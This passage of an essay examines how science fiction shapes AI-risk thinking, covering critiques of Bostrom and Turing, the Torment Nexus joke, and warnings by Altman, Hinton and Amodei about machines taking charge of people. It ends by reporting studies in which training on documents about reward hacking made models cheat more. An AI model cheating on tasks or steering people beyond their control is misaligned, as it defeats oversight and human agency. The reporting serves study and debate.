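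Grba then applies this to existential risk studies, and in particular to Bostrom, whose writing he describes as full of science-fiction tropes. He fears that researchers and rich donors with a taste for such scenarios draw money and political attention away from harms that AI is already causing. He also suspects that companies find the scenarios useful, because a large firm can argue that if advanced AI could destroy the world, only firms like itself should be allowed to build it.

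One of Grba's examples concerns protective captivity. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered what it would take to stop a lone individual from using some cheap future technology to cause devastation. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored for trouble by AI and human officers. Grba calls this a restaging of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and says Bostrom presented it without irony. That is unfair, since Bostrom wrote that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have. But the underlying worry is a good one, because someone who thinks only about preventing extinction may recommend a world uncomfortably like Underhill's in "With Folded Hands".

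Grba's most general objection is that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check predictions about it against earlier cases. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that, without a better understanding of intelligence, such speculations "cannot serve as a basis for AI policy". This is a reason to distrust precise forecasts, but it doesn't support the opposite forecast, that nothing of the kind will happen, because there are no earlier cases to check that against either. Governments also make policy about nuclear war between great powers, which has never happened.

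Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, study a different kind of story, the "sociotechnical imaginary", which is a vision of the future that a group shares and that institutions help to keep alive. They compare three texts: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that warns of extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that calls for developing AI as fast as possible, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the people AI harms today. They find that such visions tend to make one future look inevitable, and so leave less room for ordinary, adjustable regulation.

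Andreessen associates people who urge caution with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Jenny Kitzinger noticed the same habit among scientists and officials, who avoided answering public worries by blaming them on films. Science fiction can therefore make a danger look important or give someone an excuse to laugh at it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text to represent each camp, and reading a manifesto can't show that it changed a law. They claim only that these visions could shape policy. Grba makes larger claims about influence but doesn't measure it. A researcher might measure it by tracing how particular grants or laws came about and looking for cases where the people responsible would have decided differently had they never encountered the fiction.

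### Where an idea comes from

Heffernan offers the best historical evidence that fiction was part of thinking about AI from the beginning. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control", in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler's Erewhonians are so afraid of evolving machines that they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler said he was making fun of a bad analogy with Darwin's theory. Heffernan concludes that Turing took a satire literally, and that his mistake carried over into later fears of AI.

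Just before he mentioned Butler, though, Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Those reasons may be weak, but a critic has to answer them, and their strength does not depend on anything Butler wrote. The mathematician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, likewise remarked in the 1960s that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, but he still needed an argument that a machine could design a better machine.

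An idea's origin matters more when nothing else supports it. One way to check is to remove the story and see what support remains. Without "White Christmas", Daniel can still point to factory farms and to his claims about artificial minds and indifference. But there would be no reason to expect machines to grow people for electricity if *The Matrix* were removed.

An idea's origin in fiction can also explain why people examined it and neglected another that was just as plausible. Grba and Heffernan have a stronger case here, because showing that the favoured idea is reasonable would not be enough to refute them. Researchers would also have to look at which ideas have been neglected. Films do little to promote the idea that programs without language could be made to suffer by accident, for instance, so it may receive less attention than it deserves.

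### The Torment Nexus

Developers have often said that fiction inspires them. Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing barges after spaceships in Banks's Culture novels, and at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 he recommended the books as a picture of a good future with AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ended his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) with Banks's *The Player of Games*, whose hero comes from the Culture and defeats the emperor of a brutal society at that society's own game. Amodei took this to illustrate how decent values can win even in a contest that ruthless people designed. The novel isn't evidence for this appealing idea, because Banks chose the outcome.

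The standard complaint about such borrowing is a joke that the writer Alex Blechman made in 2021, shortly after Facebook announced that it would rename itself Meta. In the joke, an author invents something called the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company later boasts that "at long last, we have created the Torment Nexus" from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The phrase became a term of criticism for technology influenced by science fiction, according to Wikipedia's *Torment Nexus* article. The timing mattered because Facebook was betting on the "metaverse", a word from Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), in which people retreat into a virtual world from a country where corporations have largely replaced the government.

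The novelist Charles Stross has made the same complaint at length. According to Bleecker (2024), he accuses Musk, Jeff Bezos and the investor Peter Thiel of trying to build what they read about without thinking critically about what it would mean. In a blog post, Werdmuller (2024) quotes Stross as saying that writers like him are "popular entertainers" who aim to earn a living, not to predict the future.

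If Stross is right about that, science-fiction novels are poor blueprints. They are also unreliable warnings, a point the joke leaves out. A writer may put a harmless invention at the centre of a disaster because the plot needs one. An engineer who builds that invention may have read the book carefully and disagreed with it.

The joke also doesn't fit many of the stories about life under machines. Nobody is likely to announce a copy of AM. Williamson's humanoids are a better test because their purpose sounds good. Sledge, who invented them, had no cautionary tale to ignore. A company could likewise sell a robot that serves its owners and guards them from harm without having read "With Folded Hands" or noticing any resemblance to it.

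### Warnings about being looked after

The AI industry's public warnings have usually been about death. The best-known, a one-sentence statement the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More recently, some prominent figures have also described futures in which people survive and machines are in charge.

At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed three kinds of danger from AI. The last was that AI might take over more or less by accident, without malice. People would rely on its advice because it was better than their own judgment, until even a president could do no better than follow recommendations he didn't understand. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" is similar, except that its Machines deliberately steer people. In Altman's version, people could refuse the advice, at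 least at first, but anyone who did would fall behind those who took it.

The following month Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts. A mother with her baby was the only case he could think of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed and said she wanted AI that preserved people's dignity and agency.

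Sparrow would make the same objection as Li, since a baby has a master, however loving. The comparison is also flawed because a good mother wants her child to grow up and manage without her, while people might never catch up with a superintelligence. Its care might then never end, and a small mistake in its idea of what was good for them could last for ever. Hinton could answer that the realistic alternative is a machine that doesn't care about people at all. If so, his proposal makes the best of a loss of power that he thinks people can't avoid.

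Amodei described something similar in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wondered whether AI might watch people constantly and tell them what to do and say, so that they led good lives in a sense but had no freedom and nothing to be proud of. Like Daniel, he mentioned a television programme, saying he could produce dozens of such scenarios if he sat down with the creator of *Black Mirror*. Earlier in the essay, he complained that some people who warn about AI put others off with language that sounds like religion or science fiction.

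Amodei also suggested that the stories might affect AIs, because companies train language models on text that includes many stories about AIs rebelling. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to cheating on its tasks, without giving examples of how to cheat. The models then cheated more, while documents that described Claude as honest made them cheat less, although ordinary later training removed the most serious misbehaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly made the models' choices worse, and adding documents about good behaviour cut the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent.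 These differences shrank after further training but did not disappear. Both groups used documents written for their experiments, so they haven't shown that *The Terminator* or Ellison's story makes any model more dangerous. But if the second result holds for the much larger models that companies sell, developers might gain more by adding stories about decent machines than by removing the ones about AM.
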